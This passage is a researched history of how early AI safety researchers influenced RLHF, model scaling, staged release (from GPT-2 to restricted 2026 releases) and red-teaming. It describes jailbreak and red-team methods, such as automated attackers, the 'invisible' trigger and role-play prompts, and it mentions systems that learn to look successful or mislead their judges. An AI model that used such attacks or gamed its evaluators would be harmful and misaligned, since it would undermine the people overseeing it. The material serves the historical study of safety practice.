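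OpenAI then applied the method to GPT-3, its language model from 2020. Leike, who had moved from DeepMind, led the work with Ryan Lowe, and John Schulman and Christiano were also co-authors. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
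2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The language model practised writing answers that the reward model would score highly.

OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Even for the largest InstructGPT, the reinforcement learning took less than 2% as much computing as training GPT-3.

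InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to come from a given text. But it was no less biased, and when asked to write something toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues had trained it mainly to do what its users wanted, which makes a model safer only if its users want safe things.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Christiano believed that Schulman's team had built it. If so, each stage from the backflips to ChatGPT involved at least one co-author of "Concrete Problems".

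By 2026, AI companies were using other training methods alongside RLHF. Anthropic, which Amodei and others from OpenAI founded in 2021, developed constitutional AI, in which a language model does some of the judging that people used to do by comparing answers against a written list of principles. Anthropic's founders recalled in a conversation that their first versions were complicated, and that they then found they could treat the judging much like a multiple-choice exam, which language models were already good at. AI companies also train models on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer without anyone having to say which one they prefer.

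### Would others have done it?

Most of the method's parts were older than the safety teams. The formula for predicting choices comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they followed the same basic approach as Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, who had applied it to much simpler tasks in 2012. They claimed credit for making it work with modern neural networks. This was a real contribution because, as Christiano remembered it, most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical.

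Researchers outside OpenAI were close behind on language models too. Böhm and colleagues trained a summarising system on human ratings in 2019, at the same time as Ziegler and colleagues, though on a smaller scale, with only 2,500 rated summaries. Because this work was already under way, language models would probably have been trained on human feedback even without OpenAI's researchers.

Companies also had a commercial reason to use human feedback. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, which often failed to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues noted that companies commonly fine-tuned machine-learning systems on human data before using them in products, simply to improve their performance. A method that made people prefer a small model to one a hundred times its size would have interested any company that paid for its own computing.

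Yet other companies were slow to use RLHF. GPT-3 became available in June 2020, almost two and a half years before ChatGPT. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic of Christiano's argued that no other laboratory focused on making AI more capable had set up RLHF in the meantime, apart from Anthropic, which had largely the same staff. DeepMind had helped to invent the method, so it isn't an independent case either. Another participant said that Google's chatbot LaMDA still didn't use RLHF in early 2022.

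Without the early safety teams, companies would probably have relied for longer on imitation, which means training a model only on examples of good answers. A product can succeed with imitation alone, but Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time over a model of the same size trained only by imitation.

RLHF therefore probably would have come later without the early safety teams. Christiano accepts this, writing that RLHF was "definitely going to be done sooner or later" and that his team did it before it mattered commercially. The delay might have been a year or more after GPT-3 gave companies a reason to want the method. It's hard to be more exact, because the only companies known to have adopted RLHF early had hired the people who invented it.

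### The case that it mainly sped up commercial AI

Christiano wrote his 2023 essay to answer people who thought this work had done more harm than good. He believed the simplest plausible way to make advanced AI safe was for people, perhaps with AI's help, to judge what a system does and train it accordingly. He expected simple versions to fail eventually, because people can't evaluate everything a very capable system does. But few researchers would work on that failure while they thought the basic method was impractical. RLHF was meant to get the basic method working so researchers could move on to harder problems, such as training a system on tasks that people can't judge without help.

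Christiano's critics replied that RLHF had mainly turned language models into products. The critic who had said other laboratories were slow argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano thought RLHF mattered less. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use, because OpenAI had improved the underlying model, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He said imitation learning would have worked nearly as well as RLHF.

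Christiano and the critic both looked for evidence in actual products. Just before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released two versions of its model for developers, one trained by a form of imitation and the other with RLHF, and Christiano thought the RLHF version was only modestly better. But OpenAI might have changed other things between the two versions as well. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for its aggressive behaviour in early 2023 and which he believed had been trained without RLHF. He was guessing about the training, though, and another participant thought Microsoft had simply done the imitation badly. The 73% figure for InstructGPT is better evidence than either example, and it counts against Christiano's "nearly as well", although it measures how often people preferred InstructGPT and not how strongly.

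Christiano and the critic disagreed less about money than it first seemed. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT had added 2% to 5% to a total of that size. Christiano guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he thought the new money was unusually likely to go to companies trying to build AGI. Their guesses differed by a few months at most.

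Another reader objected that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most scientific work matters because it makes things happen sooner. Developing RLHF early could let research on its flaws start early, and that benefit has to be weighed against the harm of faster progress. This is a good answer, but if he discounts the harm because RLHF was inevitable, he has to discount the benefit for the same reason.

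Some critics also worry that RLHF hides problems, because it trains a model to avoid behaviour that looks bad, just as the robot hand learned to look as if it had grasped the object when it had missed. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without it, and that companies would otherwise have covered up the same problems with cruder fixes. He also thought RLHF made it easier to build realistic examples of systems that mislead the people judging them.

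### Safety staff and the scaling of language models

Christiano thought the strongest argument against people like him was instead that researchers worried about safety had also helped to train the large language models themselves. Amodei co-led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he, Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and others published the "scaling laws", which describe how a language model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters. Brown was then lead author on the paper introducing GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2.

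Safety was one of the reasons for building the larger models. In the conversation Anthropic published, Amodei said that RLHF had been "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because earlier models weren't smart enough for it. Chris Olah, another co-author of "Concrete Problems", added that the scaling research had been part of the safety team's work. Its members thought that if they could forecast progress in AI, people would take them and their subject more seriously. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group at OpenAI had believed more strongly than most colleagues that models would keep getting better with more computing power, and that scaling alone was not enough.

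In 2017 Amodei said his safety work might speed up AI a little. GPT-3 sped it up much more. He wanted to train it on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as a lot, and some of his colleagues argued for growing more gradually. GPT-3 then led researchers at Google and Meta to ask for more computing for language models. At DeepMind, Irving had already circulated a memo in favour of scaling that he had brought from OpenAI, and because of GPT-3 the company put more resources into scaling.

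Amodei's group expected that somebody else would build such models soon if they didn't. Large language models would have come without them, but probably not as soon. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the type of neural network that GPT models use, and Radford had developed the first GPT without any safety motive. But Google's leaders turned down a proposal to combine their research into one giant model, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT came out.

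Amodei also argued that OpenAI should build the most powerful models quickly and then hold them back while it made them safe. This could work only if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI published its methods and offered GPT-3 to customers through a controlled service, so competitors learned that scaling worked and that people would pay to use the models.

A subtler defence is that if companies hold back while chips get cheaper, someone may later use all the available computing power to make a sudden leap, leaving society less time to adjust. AI researchers call this unused computing power an "overhang". Christiano similarly argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated what AI could do and then faced a more abrupt change. But buying chips also encourages companies to make more of them. Microsoft, for example, built new data centres as well as sharing the ones it had. Spending early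 therefore uses up some of the overhang but also adds to the computing power available later.

The most convincing defence is that safety researchers needed capable models to experiment on. Christiano's 2017 prototype looked unpromising, the 2019 model copied sentences, and RLHF began to work well on language only with the larger models that followed. He had expected some of his more ambitious safety methods to become interesting with models of a few billion parameters, but was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. This shows that the research eventually needed larger models, but not that safety researchers had to be the ones to speed up their development.

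Estimates of how much safety researchers sped up AI vary widely. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. A defender of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI guessed that all the staff with similar motives had together brought it forward by six months to three years. The larger estimate covers many more people and includes GPT-3, where their influence was greatest. Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman also supported a very large GPT-3, so OpenAI would probably still have scaled up its models without its safety staff, but in smaller steps.

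## Did staged release begin with OpenAI's early staff?

OpenAI announced GPT-2, the first language model it held back, on 14 February 2019. It published the smallest of the model's four versions that day and the largest nine months later.

### The question in 2018

Most AI researchers at the time published their findings as soon as they could, often with the code. In February 2018, a report called *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* questioned this practice. Its lead author was Miles Brundage, and most of his co-authors worked at Oxford or Cambridge, with a few at OpenAI. The report focused on deliberate harm rather than the accidents covered in "Concrete Problems". It pointed out that the same technology is often useful to both attackers and defenders. For example, a program that finds flaws in software can help people repair or exploit them, and drones that deliver parcels are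 similar to drones that deliver bombs.

Such technology was hard to contain because AI research was open, and other people often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks. So besides recommending red-teaming, the report asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold work with security risks, but it left the question open. A co-author who worked at OpenAI later said that it was easy to tell people to work out better publication norms and harder to do something about it. Two months after the report, OpenAI predicted in its Charter that it would publish less. No other prominent laboratory was saying so in public.

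### Why OpenAI held GPT-2 back

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, about thirteen times as many as the first GPT. Given an opening sentence or two, it could write several paragraphs that made sense, though it often needed a few attempts. In OpenAI's best-known example, the opening described scientists discovering English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued with a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, who had found a small valley with no people or other animals.

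OpenAI staff played with GPT-2 during 2018. In anonymous interviews some years later, a senior employee recalled that he and his colleagues had wondered whether they had made a text equivalent of deepfakes, the faked videos then in the news. People urged him not to release the model before the US midterm elections in November. That winter he had it write false news stories about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. They were much better than he expected. He posted them for his colleagues, noting which ones GPT-2 had produced on the first attempt, and more of his colleagues became alarmed.

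After the arguments about misinformation on Facebook in 2016, almost anyone who watched a machine write fake news might have hesitated, with or without a theory about superintelligence. But the senior employee and a colleague on the policy team also called the decision partly symbolic. He expected AI to improve faster and faster, and thought laboratories had to start changing their publication norms while this still looked like a joke, or they would not be ready in five years, when it would be very important. Jack Clark, who led the policy team, gave MIT Technology Review a similar reason. He said that if researchers succeeded in building AGI, they would need many examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and would have to create some if none existed.

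Google's research affected when OpenAI announced GPT-2. In January 2019, Google researchers described a related design, Transformer-XL, and mentioned writing long, realistic articles as an exciting use for it. OpenAI staff concluded that Google was close to the same ability and would not try an unusual kind of release. They wanted to announce GPT-2 first so they could influence how people discussed such models. Going first also mattered because withholding GPT-2 would have achieved nothing if people could already download an equivalent model.

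### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI published a paper, some of its code and the smallest model. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code, and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker before telling the public. OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy again in six months but did not yet say it would release the larger models. It first described the plan as "staged release" in May.

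| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and some of the code |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four models, to help people and programs recognise machine writing |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release, and a model contract for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text, and an updated report |

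Between releases, OpenAI shared the larger models privately with four research groups, work it described in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). In August OpenAI reported a test by Cornell researchers in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen some of the better samples, as a propagandist would. The Cornell researchers later asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the models on a ten-point scale. According to OpenAI, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million one 6.72 and the largest 6.91. Because the largest model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million one, OpenAI became more willing to release it.

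The other results were less reassuring. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further to write propaganda for white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists. Researchers at the University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and a group at the University of Texas tested how easily people could detect its writing. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's texts, but the company had estimated in August that a useful detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If people wrote a million posts on a website, wrongly flagging 5% of them would affect 50,000 posts, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%.

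OpenAI released the largest model in November anyway. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. By then, similar models from other groups were already available, and the senior employee admitted that this had contributed to the decision. OpenAI also said it was continuing with its plan to give other developers a "test case of a full staged release process", so it is hard to tell how much the research influenced the final step. The credibility ratings came from private access to the unreleased model, and OpenAI could have obtained them without publishing any of the smaller models. Publishing those was useful mainly for observing what the public did with them.

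### Would other laboratories wait?

Whether the delay worked depended on what other groups did, because GPT-2 was not very hard to copy. Its methods were familiar, its training text came from public web pages, and the computing power cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it.

A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published Grover in late May, after about two months' work. Grover generated fake news, and people rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The team also trained versions of Grover to recognise machine-written articles. Like OpenAI, the team held back its largest text generator, but it published the training code and sent the generator to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, who led the project, checked applicants by searching their names on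 Google. He thought the greatest danger was not releasing such models, because researchers could not then prepare defences. He held back the largest one mainly to avoid annoying colleagues who disagreed, and released it in September.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and planned to publish it. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used some $43,000 worth of computing, which Google gave him. Clark soon called him and explained how propagandists might use such a model, mentioning Russia's disinformation during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy found this informative but still planned to publish.

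Leahy then spoke to an existential-safety researcher at MIRI, who told him that GPT-2 would probably do little harm. The researcher argued that more dangerous systems would come later, and that their developers would need to feel free to take their time. OpenAI's delay was an early attempt to establish that norm. The argument about propaganda had not persuaded Leahy, but this one changed his mind at once, because he did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm. His model turned out to be much weaker than the real GPT-2, so keeping it private prevented little misuse.

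Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put a 1.5-billion-parameter replica of GPT-2 online on 22 August, two days after OpenAI announced its 774-million-parameter release. They had emailed some of GPT-2's developers for technical advice and received no reply. Google gave them computing worth $500,000, but they wasted most of it, since the first of their ten attempts was the best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could have done it for less than $10,000.

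Salesforce, a business software company, followed in September with CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters. Users could choose its style, such as that of a conspiracy theory forum. Before the release, Salesforce consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and other groups. The staff gave Salesforce a list of questions about possible harms but did not say whether to publish. Salesforce kept its answers confidential.

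Other companies also held back their models. Hugging Face, an AI start-up, said in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought people overrated the danger of fake news, but it followed OpenAI's lead out of respect. In August the chip maker NVIDIA published the code for Megatron, which had 8.3 billion parameters, but not the model itself. According to the senior OpenAI employee, NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity. The code still helped anyone who could pay for the computing, and Gokaslan said it would let even a high-school student train a model like GPT-2.

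NVIDIA and Google both had a commercial interest in such projects, because researchers who trained a large model on one company's chips would find it easiest to keep using them. Google's cloud team was glad to help the Brown students but asked them to release their model quietly.

Anyone who wanted to misuse a model like the largest GPT-2 had to wait about four to seven months from February before they could download one. The delay was short, but there were signs of a norm. AI21 followed a rule even though it rejected the reason for it, and Salesforce broke the rule but defended itself at length.

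### What researchers objected to

Some AI researchers saw GPT-2 as an ordinary step in the field's progress and thought OpenAI was exaggerating its danger, perhaps to attract attention. Calling a model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and OpenAI was raising money in 2019. The company had let journalists try the model before most researchers could. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

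Researchers had better reason to complain about access. They normally learn what a model can do, and how to defend against it, by experimenting on it in many places at once. OpenAI offered Zellers and his colleagues only a demonstration version of one of the smaller models, which they could not use for their research, so they built Grover. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 and failed to get access. By restricting access, OpenAI therefore encouraged some of the copying it was trying to delay.

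OpenAI's policy staff replied that AI researchers could help detect machine-written text but knew little about how somebody might use it to bring down a government, so they wanted disinformation experts to study that question. But the policy team was too small to organise much of this work. In April 2019 one of its members warned a colleague that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions.

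Other critics thought that preventing misuse was a job for governments. One professor said that people can misuse any technology, and that even a pen can put out someone's eye. Researchers at Salesforce argued that a model's effects depend mostly on its users, who can adapt it cheaply. They estimated that training GPT-2 had cost $250,000, while adapting a similar Google model to answer questions cost $3. But a member of OpenAI's policy team argued that, because training is expensive and adapting is cheap, a developer that publishes its weights gives up its only chance to influence how people use the model. This is a good argument when few others can afford to train a similar model, but in 2019 too many could.

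### Clark's second thoughts

By 2024 Clark was at Anthropic and had become more doubtful. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that the misuses OpenAI had predicted, such as misleading news, impersonation and spam, had all happened. But they mostly involved much better models released years later, and they had done less damage than he expected. The most disruptive use was producing low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI had not listed.

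OpenAI had imagined misuse by people as skilled and well funded as itself, and few such people existed. Misuse spread when products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. Clark also regretted making claims without enough experiments. OpenAI had compared machine-written news with real news, but it had not tested its claim that GPT-2 could help people impersonate others.

Clark suspected that the slow release had backfired. He thought fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it, because they would have been less eager to prove OpenAI wrong. Leahy's account supports this, since he said that the air of danger around GPT-2 had made copying it more attractive. But if OpenAI had published the largest model in February, anyone could have misused it from the first day. The slow release still caused some delay, although the copies it provoked made that delay shorter.

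Clark also estimated that the cost of training GPT-2 had fallen from about $50,000 in 2019 to $250. He concluded that nobody can control a technology whose price falls so fast. That is a strong objection to withholding a model permanently, but staged release only has to delay full access, and its value depends on what people can do in the meantime. In 2019 they could do little, because they had no reliable way to detect GPT-2's writing.

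### From published weights to a paid service

OpenAI handled GPT-3 differently. It delayed the paper for some months and published it in May 2020. In June it began offering the model through a paid service, an early case of structured access. The service had started around January as an internal tool that let more of OpenAI's staff experiment with the model, and they soon realised they could sell it. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, which gave OpenAI a reason to show it could earn money.

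OpenAI at first admitted developers from a waiting list. It could monitor how customers used the model, vet the products they wanted to build and cut off anyone who broke its rules. Researchers could study the model without having a copy of it, which removed much of the conflict over access to GPT-2. OpenAI could also tighten its rules as it learned more, but it could not take back weights it had published.

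GPT-3 was also far harder to copy, because training it took more than a hundred times as much computing power as GPT-2. Leahy had come to believe that researchers needed an open version to study, and he helped lead EleutherAI, a volunteer group that tried to build one. Google could not lend the group enough computing power, and a worldwide chip shortage then delayed the work. In February 2022 EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. The expense of training kept others from replicating GPT-3 for longer than appeals to researchers had with GPT-2.

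OpenAI still used staged release for some other models, including CLIP, a 2021 model that matches pictures with captions. People outside OpenAI discovered that they could use CLIP to steer image generators, a use that had not been prominent in OpenAI's own thinking. A member of the policy team said that this discovery later informed its decisions. CLIP is a clearer case than GPT-2 of a developer learning something between stages that it had not known to look for.

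"Staged release" gradually lost its original meaning with services like GPT-3's. In 2019 it meant publishing weaker versions of a model before the strongest one. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) uses the term for any release in steps that leaves time to monitor misuse and study possible harms. Its examples include Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered as a hosted service. The company intended to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. More recently, people have mostly used the term for giving a few users access to a model before everyone else, without agreeing on how few or for how long.

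If a company first releases a model to only a few people, someone has to choose them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed leaving the choice to a neutral "staged release board", out of concern that outside auditors might otherwise keep quiet about a model's faults for fear that the company would end their access.

### The restricted releases of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It instead gave access to a group of organisations, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers. It argued that the same abilities that help attackers break into software could give defenders a lasting advantage. Anthropic said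 its scaling policy had not required it to hold the model back.

This was closer to responsible disclosure in the original sense than the GPT-2 release had been. OpenAI had mostly imagined possible harms, but Anthropic had found actual flaws, and the people with early access could use the time to repair their software. Anthropic also planned to test new safeguards on a weaker model first, much as OpenAI had begun with smaller versions of GPT-2. Simon Willison, a software developer who quoted the plan on his blog, found the risks credible and the delay reasonable.

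Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* objected that restricting the model concentrated power in a private company, which now knew how to break into much of the world's software. The restriction also gave thieves a much stronger reason to steal the weights. The proposed staged release board would have addressed part of this objection, but Anthropic picked its first partners itself.

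Access then widened to several hundred organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. While expanding the project, Anthropic wrote that general release would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that an older model, Opus 4.8, would answer certain questions in place of Fable 5, including ones about cybersecurity and biology.

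Vetted defenders received Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the same underlying model as the general release with some safeguards lifted. The stages therefore differed in their restrictions, whereas earlier stages had differed in model size. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards also blocked harmless requests, so it had reached general release partly by accepting cruder safeguards than it wanted.

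A lab can restrict a model and still earn some money from it. Participants in Project Glasswing could buy access to Mythos Preview for $25 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else for about two months.

### Would companies have held models back anyway?

Companies had reasons to withhold models that were unrelated to OpenAI's policy team. In July 2019 Facebook withheld a poker program because people could have used it to cheat online. In January 2020 Google withheld a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, citing safety and bias. Both decisions came after GPT-2, and the senior OpenAI employee believed that his organisation had made companies more afraid of bad press. He may be right about some of them. But large companies already had lawyers, publicity staff and managers who reviewed papers before publication.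 He himself recalled thinking, before GPT-2 came out, that Google was trying to keep its work on text generation quiet.

The evidence on Google is mixed. The company published the language model BERT in 2018, but BERT was not designed to write articles, so publishing it carried less risk of embarrassment.

Even without the early safety teams, companies would probably have begun withholding models and selling controlled access to them (structured access) at about the same time, for commercial reasons. Companies were already selling AI through online services before GPT-3, and a company that has spent millions of dollars training a model has an obvious reason not to give it away, although Meta later chose to publish the weights of its own models.

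OpenAI had more influence on the rules attached to that access. A member of its policy team said that few companies with similar services checked so closely what their customers were building. AI21 and Cohere, a Canadian company, later sold access to their own language models under very similar rules. In AI21's terms of use, the company's name linked in many places to OpenAI's Charter, presumably because someone had copied OpenAI's text without changing the links. AI21 might have written its own rules to avoid a scandal if it hadn't borrowed OpenAI's.

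Profit explains less well why OpenAI studied the risks between stages. Software companies often try a new product on a few customers first, but mainly to find faults that would put customers off. A company that only wanted to protect its revenue would not have asked terrorism researchers to make its model write jihadist propaganda and then published the result. OpenAI's staff did this partly to prepare for much more dangerous systems, which few others in the industry were doing in 2019.

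Without them, this part of staged release would probably have come later and in a weaker form. It might not have come until models became good at breaking into software, when security specialists would have expected a warning before public release because that was already the custom among themselves.

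## Where did red-teaming at AI companies come from?

Red-teaming, or trying to make a system fail in order to find its faults, is another custom that AI companies took over from security specialists. They now use the word for three different activities:

- Attacks on a computer system: testers try to fool an AI system, break into it or steal data from it.
- Searches for offensive or biased output: testers try to get a model to make a racist joke, for example, or to give out somebody's phone number.
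- Dangerous-capability evaluations: testers find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as make a weapon.

AI red-teamers' practice of attacking systems comes from the military and computer security. Their search for offensive output draws more on social media moderation, and existential-safety researchers had the most influence on dangerous-capability evaluations.

### Soldiers, hackers and moderators

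The idea of appointing someone to disagree is old. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report from the research institute Data & Society, traces it to war games and to the Catholic Church's devil's advocates, who argued against proposed saints. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the term "red team" to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States.

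Companies took longer to invite attacks on their computers. In the 1980s the press and governments portrayed hackers as criminals. Attitudes had changed by 1998, when the US Senate asked a hacker group called L0pht to testify about computer security, and many hackers went on to work as professional red-teamers. By the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders who reported flaws in their software. Until then, most companies had been more likely to threaten them than to reward them.

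Social media brought a different problem, because people can spread harassment or disinformation by using a website's features as designed, without breaking into anything. Companies asked users to flag bad posts, paid workers to review them and built software to filter them. When the companies' own models began to write text, offensive language became more embarrassing for them. One practitioner told the Data & Society researchers that people may take a model's words for the company's own voice.

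Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Peter Lee of Microsoft wrote afterwards that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

### Microsoft and Facebook

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed Microsoft's AI red team in 2018. According to Microsoft, he brought together security experts to look for weaknesses, as the company does for all its products. Forough Poursabzi separately led researchers who studied whether generative AI could harm people, through deliberate misuse or through faults its developers had missed. The two groups later merged and looked for both security flaws and harm to society.

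Facebook's red team grew out of a contest. WIRED's *Facebook's 'Red Team' Hacks Its Own AI Programs* (2020) describes a three-day "risk-a-thon" that Cristian Canton organised in 2018, in which employees competed to trip up the company's AI systems. One team confused the hate-speech filter by mixing languages in a single post. Another found an attack that Facebook did not consider urgent to fix at the time, and that somebody used in early 2019 to spread pornography on Instagram. The contest persuaded Canton to make this work his full-time job.

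These accounts don't connect either team to the safety researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI. Both companies had ordinary reasons to create such a team, since Microsoft sold software to businesses and Facebook relied on AI to filter billions of posts. Microsoft's account of its own team is less reliable on dates than a document from 2018 would be, because an early start was good publicity by the time the company was promoting the team. WIRED's article appeared more than two years before ChatGPT, when few readers cared which company had been first.

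### Advice from the safety researchers

Existential-safety researchers were also recommending red-teaming by then. In February 2017, Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER in Cambridge, led a two-day workshop in Oxford on the misuse of AI. Participants included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark from OpenAI, Viktoriya Krakovna and Jan Leike from DeepMind, and Ross Anderson, a computer-security expert at Cambridge.

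The report that followed, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), urged AI developers to use red-teaming extensively, especially in critical systems. Brundage and his co-authors put this advice under the heading of learning from the cybersecurity community, and called red-teaming a common tool in cybersecurity and military practice. They recommended it most strongly for AI-assisted hacking and for inputs designed to fool machine-learning systems. Researchers had already started working on such inputs. In 2017, for instance, they held a competition to attack and defend image-recognition programs.

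Brundage had moved to OpenAI by the time he, Avin and many others published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They recommended that every organisation developing AI run red-team exercises and share its methods. They also suggested a community of red-teamers from different companies, so that smaller developers could share the cost. The section on red-teaming concentrated on safety and security and left out bias because its contributors knew less about it.

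They also noted that a growing number of industry laboratories already had red teams, so the advice can't explain why Microsoft and Facebook set theirs up. It may have mattered more at the companies where the advisers worked. Amodei, Clark and Amanda Askell all attended the 2017 workshop, and five years later all three co-authored Anthropic's first large red-teaming study.

### DeepMind's automated attacker

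Three AI companies published large exercises in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. DeepMind's was the first. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, made one language model attack another. Their co-authors included Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on training language models with human feedback. The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and the method had three steps:

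1. An attacking model, also based on Gopher, wrote questions.
2. The chatbot answered them.
3. A smaller model, which the researchers had trained to recognise offensive text, picked out the offensive answers.

In the simplest version, the researchers gave the attacking model the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, and let it continue. It wrote 500,000 questions, and 18,444 of them (about 3.7%) drew an offensive answer from the chatbot. In a separate check, the researchers found 1,709 answers that repeated at least 13 words in a row from the chatbot's training text. When the attacking model wrote 100,000 questions asking for phone numbers, 3,206 answers contained one, including a hospital's number that the chatbot gave as its own.

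The researchers then trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning. Its reward for a question was

−log(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the chatbot's answer was offensive, as estimated by the smaller model. An answer with a p of 0.5 earned about 0.69, and one with a p of 0.99 earned about 4.6. The most aggressive version drew offensive answers more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had discovered that the chatbot behaved badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it. A security team that knows one broken window still has to check the doors.

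To keep the questions varied, the researchers penalised the attacking model for moving too far from its original behaviour. OpenAI had used the same kind of penalty on GPT-2 in 2019. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and provocative as those written by paid people.

Those human questions came from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a collection of about 5,000 conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke chatbots. Xu and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory had published it. DeepMind also used the collection to train the model that judged the answers, so the automated method depended on earlier work at a company with no early safety team. Still, of the 100 phrases the method found most likely to make the chatbot's answers offensive, 37 did not occur in Facebook's collection.

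DeepMind could also use the results to find problems to fix. For example, the chatbot kept telling a joke about dyslexic people, and the researchers found that joke 546 times in its training text.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic relied on people to attack its models. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 workers in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and collected 38,961 attacks. The workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. At each turn the model gave two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (a failure) to 4 (a great success).

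Anthropic also used the choices between replies to train a reward model, much as OpenAI had used people's choices between summaries. It then used that model to make its chatbots less harmful, which made red-teaming a source of data for RLHF.

Ganguli and colleagues compared models with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Among models trained with RLHF, the larger ones were harder to attack. This was not true of models without special safety training or models given only written examples of good behaviour. The hardest to attack were systems that generated 16 replies and kept the two that the reward model scored as least harmful, but they often avoided harm by giving evasive answers.

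The study also showed how much the results depend on who attacks the model. About 50 workers produced 80% of the attacks. The workers earned more by working faster, so some reused a template, such as asking for an insult that began with a particular letter. Anthropic's own staff succeeded by asking the model to play a malevolent character, an attack that was missing from the workers' data.

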